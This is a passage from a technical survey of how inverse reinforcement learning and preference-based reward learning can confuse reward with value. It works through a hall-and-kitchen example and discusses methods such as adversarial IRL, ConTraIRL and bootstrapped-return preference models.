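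The assumption that choices follow the exact softmax formula is easier to relax. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if the usual bonus for variety is replaced by another from a broad mathematical family. The observer still has to know which bonus it is.

Experimenters can learn how people plan by assigning them goals. If an experimenter asks people to go to the kitchen and pays them for getting there, the experimenter knows much of the reward in advance. The experimenter can then use the recordings to estimate how erratic people are, how far they look ahead, and whether they know the building, and apply that estimate to people whose wants are unknown. This assumes that the participants care about the payment and that people plan in much the same way for their own goals as for assigned ones. Both assumptions are open to doubt, but they are far weaker than assuming the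 reward is known, and further experiments can test them.

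## Choosing what the reward may depend on

Watching people in two buildings separates reward from value only if each step has the same reward in both. This assumes that the reward can depend on the place and the step, but not on the building. Anyone who builds a learned reward makes such assumptions when choosing its inputs, often by using whatever data is available. An extra input may give the program a new way to mix value into the reward, although the program can also learn to ignore that input.

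Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. The analyst assumes that some variable changes what people can expect later but not what they enjoy now. Suppose a notice in the hall announces on some mornings that the kitchen is locked. The notice changes what walking left can lead to, but not how pleasant the walk is. If fewer people go left on those mornings, it must be because they don't expect to get into the kitchen. An analyst who lets the reward for walking left depend on the notice can't conclude this, because people might dislike walking left on those mornings.

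*Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) collects real examples. Under one American drug insurance scheme, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of further prescriptions until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost. Late in the year, a patient just below the threshold paid the same for a drug as one far below it, but had more reason to expect high prices soon. If patients near the threshold cut back before reaching it, they must have been looking ahead.

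This example reveals the discount factor, which is how much people care about the future, but not what they want. The same is true of the best-known theorem on the subject. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that an exclusion restriction can determine the discount factor, but they restrict a "current value" rather than the reward. The current value compares two plans. One takes some action now, a reference action next and the best actions after that. The other takes the reference action twice and then the best actions. This quantity already contains some future reward. Abbring and Daljord find it hard to think of natural situations that hold it fixed while the future changes, and they note that applied papers often cite the theorem as if it were about the reward itself.

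Abbring and Daljord get a weaker result when they restrict the reward itself, because several discount factors may then fit the same choices. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 fit equally well. A person who cares little about a future that varies a lot can respond as strongly as one who cares a great deal about a future that varies little.

Chou (2016), in *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models*, uses exclusion restrictions to recover the rewards as well. In Chou's application, married women decide each year whether to work. A husband's experience and education affect his future income, but given his current income, they don't affect what the household can spend today. If such variables shift the future enough to satisfy a rank condition, the analyst can identify the rewards of both choices without fixing the reward of one of them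 in every state. When Chou did fix the reward of one choice in advance, slower growth in husbands' earnings seemed to have almost no effect on whether wives worked. Without that assumption, Chou predicted that fewer women with below-median experience would work.

### When the building becomes an input

The algebra of the previous section shows what happens if we drop the restriction. Write e for the building. For softmax choice, every reward that fits has the form

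r(s, a, e) = λ log π_e(a | s) + v_e(s) − γE_e[v_e(s′)],

where π_e gives the choice probabilities in building e, and E_e averages over the next states there. If the reward doesn't depend on e, the right-hand side must be the same for every building. This gives equations that link v₁ to v₂, and those equations separate reward from value. If the reward may depend on e, the equations disappear and each v_e is free. Setting them all to zero gives r = λ log π_e, which fits every building perfectly while treating people as if they never looked ahead. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator.

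In the small case with the locked rooms, people can only stay or move between the hall and the door, and in building two half of all moves fail. Suppose staying at the door earns 1 and everything else earns 0, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before. From the hall, people try to move 66.5 per cent of the time in building one and 64.9 per cent in building two, where an attempt is less likely to get them to the door. A reward that takes the building as input can score an attempt at log 0.665 = −0.41 in building one and log 0.649 = −0.43 in building two, as if people found moving slightly less pleasant in building two. A shared reward leaves one free number in this case, while a reward that depends on the building leaves four, plus two more for each further building.

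Another advantage of a shared reward is that it can be tested. The two buildings supply four facts about choices, and a shared reward can freely match only three of them, so the fourth is a test. Abbring and Daljord show that exclusion restrictions have such testable consequences, whereas the unrestricted model can match any choices. If a reward that takes the building as input fits perfectly, the fit is therefore no evidence that it captures what people want.

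The restriction is sometimes false. If the door in building two is heavy, people may dislike pushing it, and a reward that ignores the building will treat that effort as a difference in value. Adding the force needed for each step as an input would be better than adding a label for the building, because people feel the force and its reward can still be the same in every building. Even without the label, a reward that takes a camera image as input can depend on the building through its wallpaper.

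### Rewards for places only

Leaving the action out of the reward is a stronger restriction, and it can help even with a single building. Fu, Luo and Levine made this the basis of adversarial IRL in 2018. One network learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learner, while the learner is trying to make its steps indistinguishable from the expert's. The score that the first network uses has two parts,

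f(s, s′) = ρ(s) + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

The second part is a shaping term meant to absorb value, so that ρ is left with the reward. After training, the user keeps ρ and throws φ away.

The hall example shows why this can work. In the table of all rewards that fit people heading for the kitchen, the free numbers were h for the hall, d for the door and p for the passage. Suppose the reward depends only on where the robot arrives. Going back from the door and going back from the passage both end in the hall, so they must earn the same reward. This means d − 0.9h = p − 0.9h, so d = p. Staying at the door and walking there from the hall both end at the door, so 0.1d = h − 0.9d, which gives h = d. All three numbers therefore equal a single number c. Every step inside the building earns 0.1c, entering the study earns c and entering the kitchen earns 1 + c.

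The remaining freedom is harmless here, because earning c at once is worth the same as earning 0.1c at every step forever. The table of advantages no longer fits, and neither does the reward for someone who enjoys reaching the door and gets nothing from the kitchen. The restriction can also be tested, because it requires the odds of going left in the hall to equal the odds of staying rather than turning back at the door, divided by the same odds in the passage. For the people in the table, the odds of staying are 5.9 at the door and 0.235 in the passage, and their ratio matches the 25 to 1 observed in the hall.

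Fu and colleagues' proof has two conditions on the dynamics. First, an action taken in a given state must always have the same outcome. Second, chains of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them. Removing the "stay" action breaks the second condition. The hall can lead to the door or the passage, which links those two, and each of them can lead to the hall or a room, which links the hall to the rooms, but nothing now links the two groups. The reward therefore has a second free number, and one of the rewards that fit gives 0.5 for arriving at the door or the passage, −0.45 for arriving in the hall, and 1 for the kitchen. A robot trained on it in the same building goes to the kitchen. If the robot then gets its "stay" action back, standing at the door for ever earns 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so it never enters.

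The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. This matters because value depends on the average over everything that might happen next, while the shaping term uses only the next state that did occur. When moves can fail, f generally cannot equal the true advantage, so the proof no longer applies. A more basic objection is that people care about actions as well as places. A reward that depends only on places cannot express a hatred of turning back, so the method will return the nearest reward that does depend only on places, which may describe a dislike of the hall instead.

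### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Amin, Jiang and Singh proposed repeated IRL in 2017 for a system that acts on a person's behalf in one task after another. The reward in each task is the sum of a known task reward and an unknown personal reward that stays the same:

r(s, a, g) = θ(s, a) + R_g(s, a).

Whenever the system does something the person would not have done, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to need few such demonstrations. In the hall, R_g might be 1 for entering the room the person asked for, while θ includes the person's dislike of robots in the passage.

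This form prevents much of the conflation that a goal makes possible. The door has a value of 1 when the goal is the kitchen and 0.81 when it is the study, and a single θ can't contain both numbers. Any shaping must go into θ and so must be the same for every goal, which leaves three free numbers in total instead of three for each goal. Some value can still enter θ through those three numbers, and removing them takes a second building or a known action.

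This approach is most vulnerable to errors in the task reward. Suppose an analyst assigns a reward of 1 to reaching the kitchen, but the person gets only 0.6 from it. If all the demonstrations have this goal, θ absorbs the 0.4 difference, which then looks like an aversion to kitchens. No shared θ is correct if the person's tastes change with the task, as when someone minds the passage only while carrying soup.

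An analyst who fixes the whole reward can use the data to infer people's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the players' choice of serves revealed their beliefs about how different serves affect their chances of winning.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, fix the form of the reward and leave only the goal unknown. An action earns (1 − γ) times the probability that it leads straight to the goal. Inferring the reward then means inferring which goal the person has. If τ is the observed trajectory, the probability of each goal is

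p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp(Σ r_g(s, a) − log Z_g),

where p(g) is how likely the goal was beforehand, and Z_g is, up to a constant, the average of exp(Σ r_g) over all possible trajectories.

The term Z_g corrects for goals that people reach by accident. Suppose someone's walk passes through a busy landing, which half of all possible routes cross, and a remote storeroom, which only one route in a hundred crosses. If visiting the goal earns 1, the walk earns the same reward whichever was the goal. But Z_g is 1.86 for the landing and 1.02 for the storeroom, so the storeroom is 1.8 times as likely to have been the goal. If visiting the goal earns 10, the odds rise to about 50 to 1. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which looks for the reward whose best policy visits the same states as the demonstrator, can make systematic errors because it omits this term.

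The program trains without demonstrations. It sets itself goals in places it has rarely visited, learns to reach them, and learns to infer the goal from a trajectory. From one demonstration, it can then infer the goal and pursue it without further training. One of its networks learns value by estimating how likely each action is to lead eventually to each goal. But the program uses that network only to choose actions. The reward remains the fixed formula, so it cannot depend on the learned value.

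The drawback is that every demonstrator must have a goal. Someone who strolls through the passage to look at the pictures and ends up in the study will seem to have wanted to reach the study. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that what their method can express depends on how one describes the state. In principle, a richer description can turn any reward into a goal, for example by including whether the person has seen the pictures, but they warn that it may be hard to design.

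### Letting tasks share information

Demonstrations often have no goal labels. Yu and colleagues' meta-IRL (2019) infers the label with a network that turns a demonstration into a latent context, a short list of numbers that represents the task. The reward takes this list as an input, so a single demonstration of a new task is enough to select a reward for it.

The latent context can represent anything that differs between demonstrations. Suppose some demonstrations come from the original building and others from the one where builders have swapped the rooms. A walk through the passage into the kitchen can only have come from the second building, so a network that summarises the walk can easily record the building along with the goal. The reward then depends on the building, although nobody chose to make it an input, and the exclusion restriction no longer holds. Collecting all the demonstrations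 in one building avoids this but loses the evidence that a second building provides.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a different shortage. Each commuter on a rail network has their own tastes but uses only a few lines, so no one commuter's record covers the network. Tran and colleagues model each person's choice probabilities as a mixture of k shared patterns, with k weights per person. They can then predict what a commuter would do at a station they have never visited, as long as the people who do visit it are varied enough to reveal all the patterns there. The slow step of inferring rewards from behaviour runs once per pattern instead of once per person. With 128 tasks, the method was up to 13 times as fast as a rival method that handles each task separately.

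In this method, people share patterns of behaviour rather than rewards, and behaviour already reflects value. Sharing therefore fills gaps in the data but doesn't determine which of the rewards that fit the data is the right one. Tran and colleagues choose among them by separately assuming that some weighted average of the rewards in each state equals a known number, which is the same for every task.

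The result then depends on the weights. If we weight all the actions in a state equally and assume that their rewards average zero, the hall's bare rule about the kitchen becomes 0.37 for entering the kitchen, 0.21 for going left from the hall, −0.21 for going right, and 0.16 for turning back in the passage. Most of the kitchen's reward has moved to the steps that lead there. If we put all the weight on "stay" at the door and in the passage, and on "right" in the hall, we have the method of a known action again, and it recovers the bare rule exactly for both goals. Both assumptions seem equally harmless, and we can't tell from the behaviour in this building which to use.

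### ConTraIRL: one term for dynamics and one for the goal

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) deliberately makes the reward depend on the dynamics, whereas the methods so far try to keep them out or bring them in by accident. The reward is meant to work for new pairings of dynamics and goals. For example, if a robot has seen experts run forward with a damaged front leg and backward with a damaged back leg, it should be able to work out how to run backward with a damaged front leg.

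For each source pairing, the program gets one complete trajectory of an expert's states, without the actions. For the target pairing, it gets only "anchors", a random 20 per cent of the states from one expert trajectory. Each state has a phase label showing how far the behaviour has progressed on a scale of 20 stages. Rules written in advance assign these labels from quantities such as joint positions, speeds and the share of the time that has passed.

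Two separate neural networks, called encoders, turn a state into short lists of numbers. The dynamics encoder Φ_d takes the state and the dynamics d, and the goal encoder Φ_g takes the state and the goal g. Training pulls two expert states together in the dynamics encoder if they share the dynamics and the phase, even when their goals differ, and pushes them apart otherwise. The goal encoder does the same with the roles of goal and dynamics reversed. For each phase ψ, the program then averages the codes of the source experts, which gives z_d(ψ) for the dynamics and z_g(ψ) for the goal. The reward is

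R(s, d, g, ψ) = Φ_d(s, d) · z_d(ψ) + Φ_g(s, g) · z_g(ψ).

Each dot product measures how closely the code of the robot's state resembles the average expert code for the same phase. Because the codes have length at most 1, the reward lies between −2 and 2. As in adversarial IRL, the encoders also learn to separate the robot's states from the experts', while the robot learns to get more reward, which makes it look more like the experts.

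Gui and colleagues tested this on four simulated bodies. They varied the dynamics by disabling legs or joints, and the goals by changing the direction or speed of movement. In new pairings of dynamics and goal, robots trained on the learned reward achieved 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's true return, compared with 89 to 92 per cent for the best rival on each body. A version of adversarial IRL with state-only rewards, which received the dynamics and the goal as a single input, reached 82 to 86 per cent. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch while avoiding a pillar. The source experts had covered each task and each pillar position, but not the combinations in the test. ConTraIRL succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for the next best method.

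Separate encoders matter a great deal in this design. With a single encoder for both factors, the return on the three bodies tested fell to between 27 and 59 per cent. But a rival that uses one joint representation reached 88 to 92 per cent, so this result doesn't show that a reward must separate the two factors to do well. The separation is also incomplete. A classifier given only the goal codes identified the dynamics 34.5 per cent of the time (chance is 20 per cent), and one given only the dynamics codes identified the goal 43.6 per cent of the time (chance is 25 per cent). Gui and colleagues attribute most of this to a tolerance in the training objective, which lets codes from different groups stay slightly similar.

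On the simulated cheetah, the program's return depended heavily on the anchors. It was 95 per cent of the expert's when the program was given 20 per cent of the target states, 53 per cent when it was given 10 per cent of them, 27 per cent with 5 per cent, and 4 per cent with none. All the rival methods also failed without anchors, and Gui and colleagues say that working without them is outside the scope of the paper. So to build the reward for a new pairing, the program needs samples of where an expert goes in that pairing as well as what it has learned about each factor.

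The hall example shows why. Suppose the source experts go to both rooms in the original building, but only to the kitchen in the building with the rooms swapped. The new pairing is the study in the swapped building, where the right route is to the door and then forward. Let the phase be the number of steps taken, and assume ideal encoders, so that each reward term is 1 if a source expert with that factor was in that place at that phase, and 0 otherwise.

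After one step, the source expert in the swapped building was in the passage on the way to the kitchen, and the one in the original building was in the passage on the way to the study. The passage therefore scores 2 and the door scores 0, although the door is the right choice. After two steps, the kitchen scores 1 from the dynamics term and the study scores 1 from the goal term. With γ = 0.9, going through the passage to the kitchen earns 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, while going through the door to the study earns only 0.9, so the robot ends up in the wrong room.

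We can now add two anchors from an expert in the new pairing: the door after one step and the study after two. Training pulls their codes towards those of the source experts with the same factor and phase, so in the ideal case each of these places scores 2. The correct route then earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the robot takes it. Its behaviour now matches the expert's, but the score of 2 for reaching the door does not reflect anything the expert wants. The door scores well because this building's floor plan puts it on the route of experts with this goal.

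Where an expert goes depends on what the expert wants, on the dynamics and on how well the expert plans. A reward for resembling the expert at each phase combines all three. We can't isolate what the expert wants by keeping the goal term and dropping the dynamics term, because the goal term also gives credit for each stage on the way. The phase labels bring a measure of progress into the reward by making it possible to reward the robot for being in the right place at the right time, although, as Gui and colleagues correctly point out, the labels are not rewards.

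Gui and colleagues also report that the learned return closely follows the true return during training. This is good evidence that the reward is useful for training but weak evidence that it captures what the expert wants, since any good measure of resemblance to a successful expert would also rise with the true return.

### Inputs and their risks

| What the reward may depend on | Main risk |
|---|---|
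| Place only | Wants about actions, such as avoiding effort, appear as likes and dislikes of places |
| Place and action | One number per state stays free, so value can enter every reward |
| A shared personal reward plus a known task reward | Errors in the task reward look like personal tastes |
| A goal, with a fixed reward for reaching it | People who were not pursuing a goal appear to have one |
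| A goal, with no fixed form | Value can enter separately for each goal |
| A context inferred from demonstrations | The context may record the building as well as the task |
| The building or its dynamics | The reward can fit every building with value alone |
| A phase or progress label | Being on schedule counts as good in itself |

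## Choosing a model of how people compare behaviour

Demonstrations show only what people choose to do, but a researcher can also ask people to compare clips of behaviour they rarely choose, such as the robot turning back at the kitchen door. A program that learns from the answers needs a model of how people choose between clips based on what they want. As the worked example showed, the usual model has no term for where a clip leads, so people's expectations about that can end up in the reward. Two newer models account for those expectations.

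### Three ways to score a clip

All three models use the Bradley–Terry formula, each with a different score. Suppose a clip starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T after T steps, with rewards r₀, r₁, … and advantages A₀, A₁, ….

- The partial return is r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1). A 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues made this the usual model.
- The cumulative advantage is A₀ + γA₁ + … + γ^(T−1) A_(T−1). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed it under the name "regret", which is the same sum with the sign reversed.
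- The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus γ^T V̂(s_T), where V̂ is the person's own estimate of value, right or wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed this version.

Ranking behaviour by partial return can produce odd results. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far.

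One pair of clips distinguishes all three models in the hall when the goal is the kitchen. In one clip, the robot turns back from the passage to the hall, which is the right decision in a poor position. In the other, it waits at the door for one step, which wastes time in a good position.

| Score | Turning back from the passage | Waiting at the door | Favoured clip | Favoured clip if the person thinks the rooms are swapped |
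|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | neither | neither |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −0.1 | turning back | waiting |
| Bootstrapped return | 0.81 | 0.9 | waiting | turning back |

These preferences are weak, with the favoured clip winning about 52 per cent of the time. If the kitchen were worth 10 instead of 1, the favoured clip would win 73 per cent of the time under cumulative advantage and 71 per cent under bootstrapped return.

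When every move succeeds, the values in the middle of a clip cancel, so the cumulative advantage equals the partial return plus γ^T V(s_T) − V(s₀). Unlike the bootstrapped return, it subtracts the value of the starting place and uses the true value function instead of the person's estimate.

### How value becomes the learned reward

Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, but the program assumes partial return. Marklund and colleagues work out the result for the simplest data, in which both clips last one step and start in the same place. The reward depends only on the place, and we can leave out discounting.

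Both clips start at s₀. The first ends at x and the second at y. The person scores them r(s₀) + V̂(x) and r(s₀) + V̂(y). The reward for s₀ cancels, so the chance of picking the first clip depends only on V̂(x) − V̂(y). The program adds up a learned reward r̂ over the two places in each clip, so r̂(s₀) also cancels and its prediction depends only on r̂(x) − r̂(y).

The program's loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal the real ones. Setting r̂ = V̂ achieves this for every pair, so any other best fit must too. The formula gives a different probability for each different gap in score, so r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V̂(x) − V̂(y) for every pair of places that people compare. If chains of such pairs connect all the places, the equality holds between any two of them. The learned reward is then the person's value function plus a constant.

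This applies to the hall if the reward of 1 is attached to the kitchen itself instead of the step into it. The values become 1 for the kitchen, 0.9 for the door, 0.81 for the hall, 0.729 for the passage and 0 for the study. Comparing steps from the hall links the door with the passage. Comparing steps from the door links the door to the hall and the kitchen, and comparing steps from the passage links the passage to the hall and the study, so all five places are connected. The program learns those five numbers plus a constant, although the person wants only the kitchen. Before the constant is added, standing at the door earns nine tenths as much as being in the kitchen, and a robot trained on this reward can collect that amount repeatedly.

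The constant can itself cause harm. Knox and colleagues point out that under partial return without discounting, adding a constant to every reward never changes which of two equally long clips a person picks. But in a task that ends when the robot reaches its goal, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 teaches the robot to avoid the goal.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), by some of the same researchers, examines a related mistake. If people choose by cumulative advantage but the program assumes they choose by partial return, using the advantages as the reward fits the data perfectly. In the worked example, the program would therefore learn the table of advantages as the reward.

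Marklund and colleagues note that with longer clips, the fit returns a mixture of reward and value rather than the exact value function. This is because the person counts the value of the final place once, while the program has to spread it over every step. Suppose people compare waiting at the door with waiting in the passage. Neither earns any reward, but the door is worth 0.19 more. If the clips last one step, the program must score each step at the door 0.171 higher than each step in the passage. If they last ten steps, the difference falls to 0.010, because the final value is further away and is spread over ten steps.

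No single reward can fit the clips of both lengths, so the result depends on which clips the researcher shows. Marklund and Van Roy construct a case in which the program ranks two actions in the wrong order. The worse action earns 0 and its clip ends in a place the person values at 1, while the better action earns 0.5 and its clip ends in a place valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so people pick the clip with the worse action 82 per cent of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the program gives the worse action the higher reward. This can happen even if the person's values are correct.

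### Fitting the forecast separately

The obvious repair is to give the person's forecast its own function, V̂. The program fits r and V̂ together, then keeps only r, much as adversarial IRL discards the shaping term from its score. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which the learned r is correct even if the person is badly mistaken about the world.

The theorem assumes two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures, including gambles over them. The second is that the person imagines how each clip would continue, using a single picture of how the world works and how the robot will act, and prefers the clip whose imagined future they prefer. The picture may be wrong, but in it, how often the robot visits each place in the long run must not depend on where it starts.

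These axioms imply that some pair of functions (r, V̂) ranks all clips by bootstrapped return exactly as the person does. The theorem also states that in every such pair, r represents the person's preferences between endless futures.

Mistaken beliefs affect a person's comparisons only through V̂, which cancels when two clips end in the same place, so they don't distort r. The proof uses such clips to measure each step's reward against those of the best and worst steps. One long clip repeats the step being measured, while another mixes the best and worst steps in a chosen proportion. The proportion at which the person's preference switches shows where the step's reward lies between the two extremes. This determines r up to its scale and an added constant, neither of which matters when comparing endless futures.

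The long clips are needed because short ones may reveal only the order in which someone ranks outcomes. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who never makes a mistake ranks the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth 11. If picks follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, short clips can be enough, because how often someone picks one clip over another also reveals how much the two differ in value.

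In the hall, people's choices between two short clips can distinguish rewards that demonstrations cannot. One clip shows the robot turning back from the door, and the other shows it turning back from the passage. Both end in the hall, so the value people place on the hall counts equally for both. Someone who chooses by bootstrapped return would pick each clip half the time if their reward were the bare rule about the kitchen. They would pick the passage clip 55 per cent of the time if their reward were the table of advantages, and 73 per cent of the time if they enjoyed arriving at the door and hated turning back from it.

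This works only if the two clips start in different states. Adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtracting Φ from V̂ lowers every clip's score by Φ(s₀). If both clips start in the same state, their scores fall by the same amount and the predicted choice between them doesn't change. Two answers to the same prompt always start in the same state, so comparing them can't determine the offset for each prompt.

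### Goals and mistaken beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the effect of beliefs with a robot on a grid. A person wants it to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A shows a single step to the left, and clip B shows two steps by another route. A always has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −2 for B. But a person will prefer B if they think the left side is a dead end, and A if they think the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

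Suppose the grid doesn't wrap round, but the person thinks it does and picks A. A program that assumes cumulative advantage, and assumes that the person knows the grid, will infer a large reward on the left. A program that fits bootstrapped return can attribute the pick to a high V̂ at the left edge and still place the reward at the treasure.

The same mistake is easy to make in the hall. If a person wants the kitchen but thinks the rooms are swapped, their advantages match the table's column for the study. A program that knows the real floor plan and assumes cumulative advantage will conclude the person wants the study.

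Marklund and Van Roy tested whether a program could recover one goal from two simulated people with different beliefs. Both wanted a robot on a grid of 25 squares to reach the top right corner and stay there. Both expected it to get closer to the goal with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stay put. But one thought that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side, and so placed a high value on every corner. The simulated people compared randomly generated clips of length three, choosing between them by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the clips' bootstrapped returns. To make the task harder, the researchers removed pairs of clips that ended on the same square.

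The program recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for a modest result, since a reward of zero everywhere would have an error of 0.2. Multiplying the person's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower, because the forecast then outweighed the rewards. Comparing only clips that ended on the same square made learning faster, especially when the values were large.

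The people in this simulation chose exactly as the program assumed. The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's answers for other combinations, assuming unlimited data of a suitable kind. "Yes" means the program learns a reward that leads to the behaviour the person wants. In the two rows for cumulative advantage, this applies only to the environment where people made the comparisons.

| How people choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
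|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative advantage, mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other models in every row. It includes partial return as the special case where V̂ is zero everywhere. But when people have mistaken beliefs and judge decisions by their advantage, the program can fit their choices perfectly by setting V̂ to zero and using the mistaken advantages as the reward. So how well bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs depends on how people choose.

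### How people really choose

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Ordinary moves cost 1 and moves on brick cost 2, while coins added 1 and roadblocks took 1 away. The researchers taught people these rules by letting them play, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. After removing people who failed a test of understanding or who preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 of the 143 people.

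Cumulative advantage predicted people's picks better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. The change in value from the start of a clip to its end also predicted picks among pairs with the same difference in partial return. This is strong evidence that people consider more than the rewards within a clip.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a model in which the weights on the three parts of the score could vary, which is more useful for telling cumulative advantage from bootstrapped return. With a weight of 1 on the rewards in the clip, the best-fitting weights were −0.53 on the value of the starting place and 0.94 on the value of the final place. Cumulative advantage requires −1 and 1, bootstrapped return 0 and 1, and partial return 0 and 0. People in this game were therefore about halfway between cumulative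 advantage and bootstrapped return. The more flexible model also predicted their picks better, with a loss of 0.55.

If the weights are rounded to −0.5 and 1, a program that fits bootstrapped return in the hall can match such people exactly by shaping the reward with half of the value function as the potential. The learned reward for each step is then half the true reward plus half the advantage. For example, turning back from the door scores −0.095, although the person does not dislike it. The best behaviour in this building stays the same, but half of the conflation remains.

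Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model with a separate term for the starting place. The program could then match these people's picks without changing the reward, but it could also match them with a different reward. For any clips that can occur in the hall, it could move a potential between the reward, the start term and the end term without affecting any pick. Comparing turning back from the door with turning back from the passage would therefore no longer distinguish the three rewards.

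Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and calculated all values from the true reward and dynamics. The results therefore only show how people choose when they know roughly how the world works, not when they are wrong about it.

The choice of model also affected the learned behaviour. Programs that assumed cumulative advantage learned nearly optimal behaviour from small sets of these human comparisons more often than programs that assumed partial return. With larger sets, both always succeeded. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help partial return, by including clips that ended early. Without those comparisons, programs that assumed partial return did worse than a robot that moved at random.

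### Praise for good decisions

People also judge decisions when they give rewards and punishments directly. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without stepping into the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

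The researchers then added up the responses around a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden to the starting point. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.20. A dog that only maximised treats would keep walking round the loop. 92 per cent of people said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so a belief that dogs live in the moment doesn't explain why people overlooked this.

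Marklund and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people's feedback often describes how good an action is rather than its immediate reward. That fits 17 people, who rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. But another 17 rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even if it led away from the house. Only one person gave feedback that suited a dog maximising its treats.

Even the 17 who judged correctness did not report exact advantages. An advantage is never positive, so advantages cannot add up to a gain around a loop. These people praised correct moves, for which the advantage is zero. This bonus largely cancels when people compare clips of equal length, but it stays in the reward when they rate behaviour directly.

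In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight days. On the last day the dog walked the same loop, and 24 of them still gave it a positive total. The average total fell to 0.67 as people gave smaller rewards for moves the dog had already learned. Their feedback therefore depended on both the move and what they thought the dog knew.

### Whose forecast counts

The value of a place depends on what the robot will do next, and people may expect different behaviour. Cumulative advantage assumes that they imagine a robot that acts perfectly. *SP3O* (2026) instead uses a forecast for the policy that people are judging. It argues that they then need to understand only the part of the environment where that policy takes the robot, and can learn some of this from the clips.

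If people expect the robot to choose at random, the door is worth 0.63 and the passage 0.15, compared with 1 and 0.81 if they expect a perfect robot. The gap is larger for the random robot because a perfect robot would soon correct a wrong turn, while a random one might end up in the study. People who choose by bootstrapped return would pick "left" over "right" from the hall 61 per cent of the time if they expected a random robot and 54 per cent if they expected a perfect one, even though they want the same thing and know the floor plan equally well in both cases.

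*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. It also gives an example in which training produces a worse policy because people misjudge the agent's abilities.

Bootstrapped return allows for any of these forecasts, but it requires a single V̂ for the whole dataset. Pooling answers from people who expect different things violates this condition. One person's answers can violate it too, because people can learn from the clips. Someone who thinks the rooms are swapped may see the robot go from the door into the kitchen and judge every later clip differently. Marklund and Van Roy mention this kind of learning as a possible extension of their model.

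Naming a goal in the question can also change the forecast. Half the questions might ask which clip is better for reaching the kitchen, and half which is better for reaching the study. If the reward takes the goal as an input but V̂ doesn't, V̂ can't be higher at the door for one goal and higher at the passage for the other. With one-step clips, the program then has to score "left" 0.171 above "right" when the goal is the kitchen and 0.171 below it when the goal is the study, so the floor plan enters the reward through the goal.

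V̂ therefore also needs the goal as an input. The data must then include, for each goal, comparisons that can separate V̂ from r, such as clips with different starts and the same end. The question's wording may also have an effect, since asking about the study encourages people to imagine a robot trying to get there, whereas an open question leaves them to guess its aim. The priming experiment makes such an effect plausible, but it changed beliefs about ability, not goals.

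### Teaching people to answer by one model

Researchers can also try to get people to answer the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a delivery game like the earlier one. They taught all participants the same rewards, so that only their way of answering would differ.

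The most direct intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. Each display moved people's choices significantly towards the matching preference model, although nobody told them to use the numbers. This shows that people can change how they answer, but researchers can compute the numbers only if they already know the reward.

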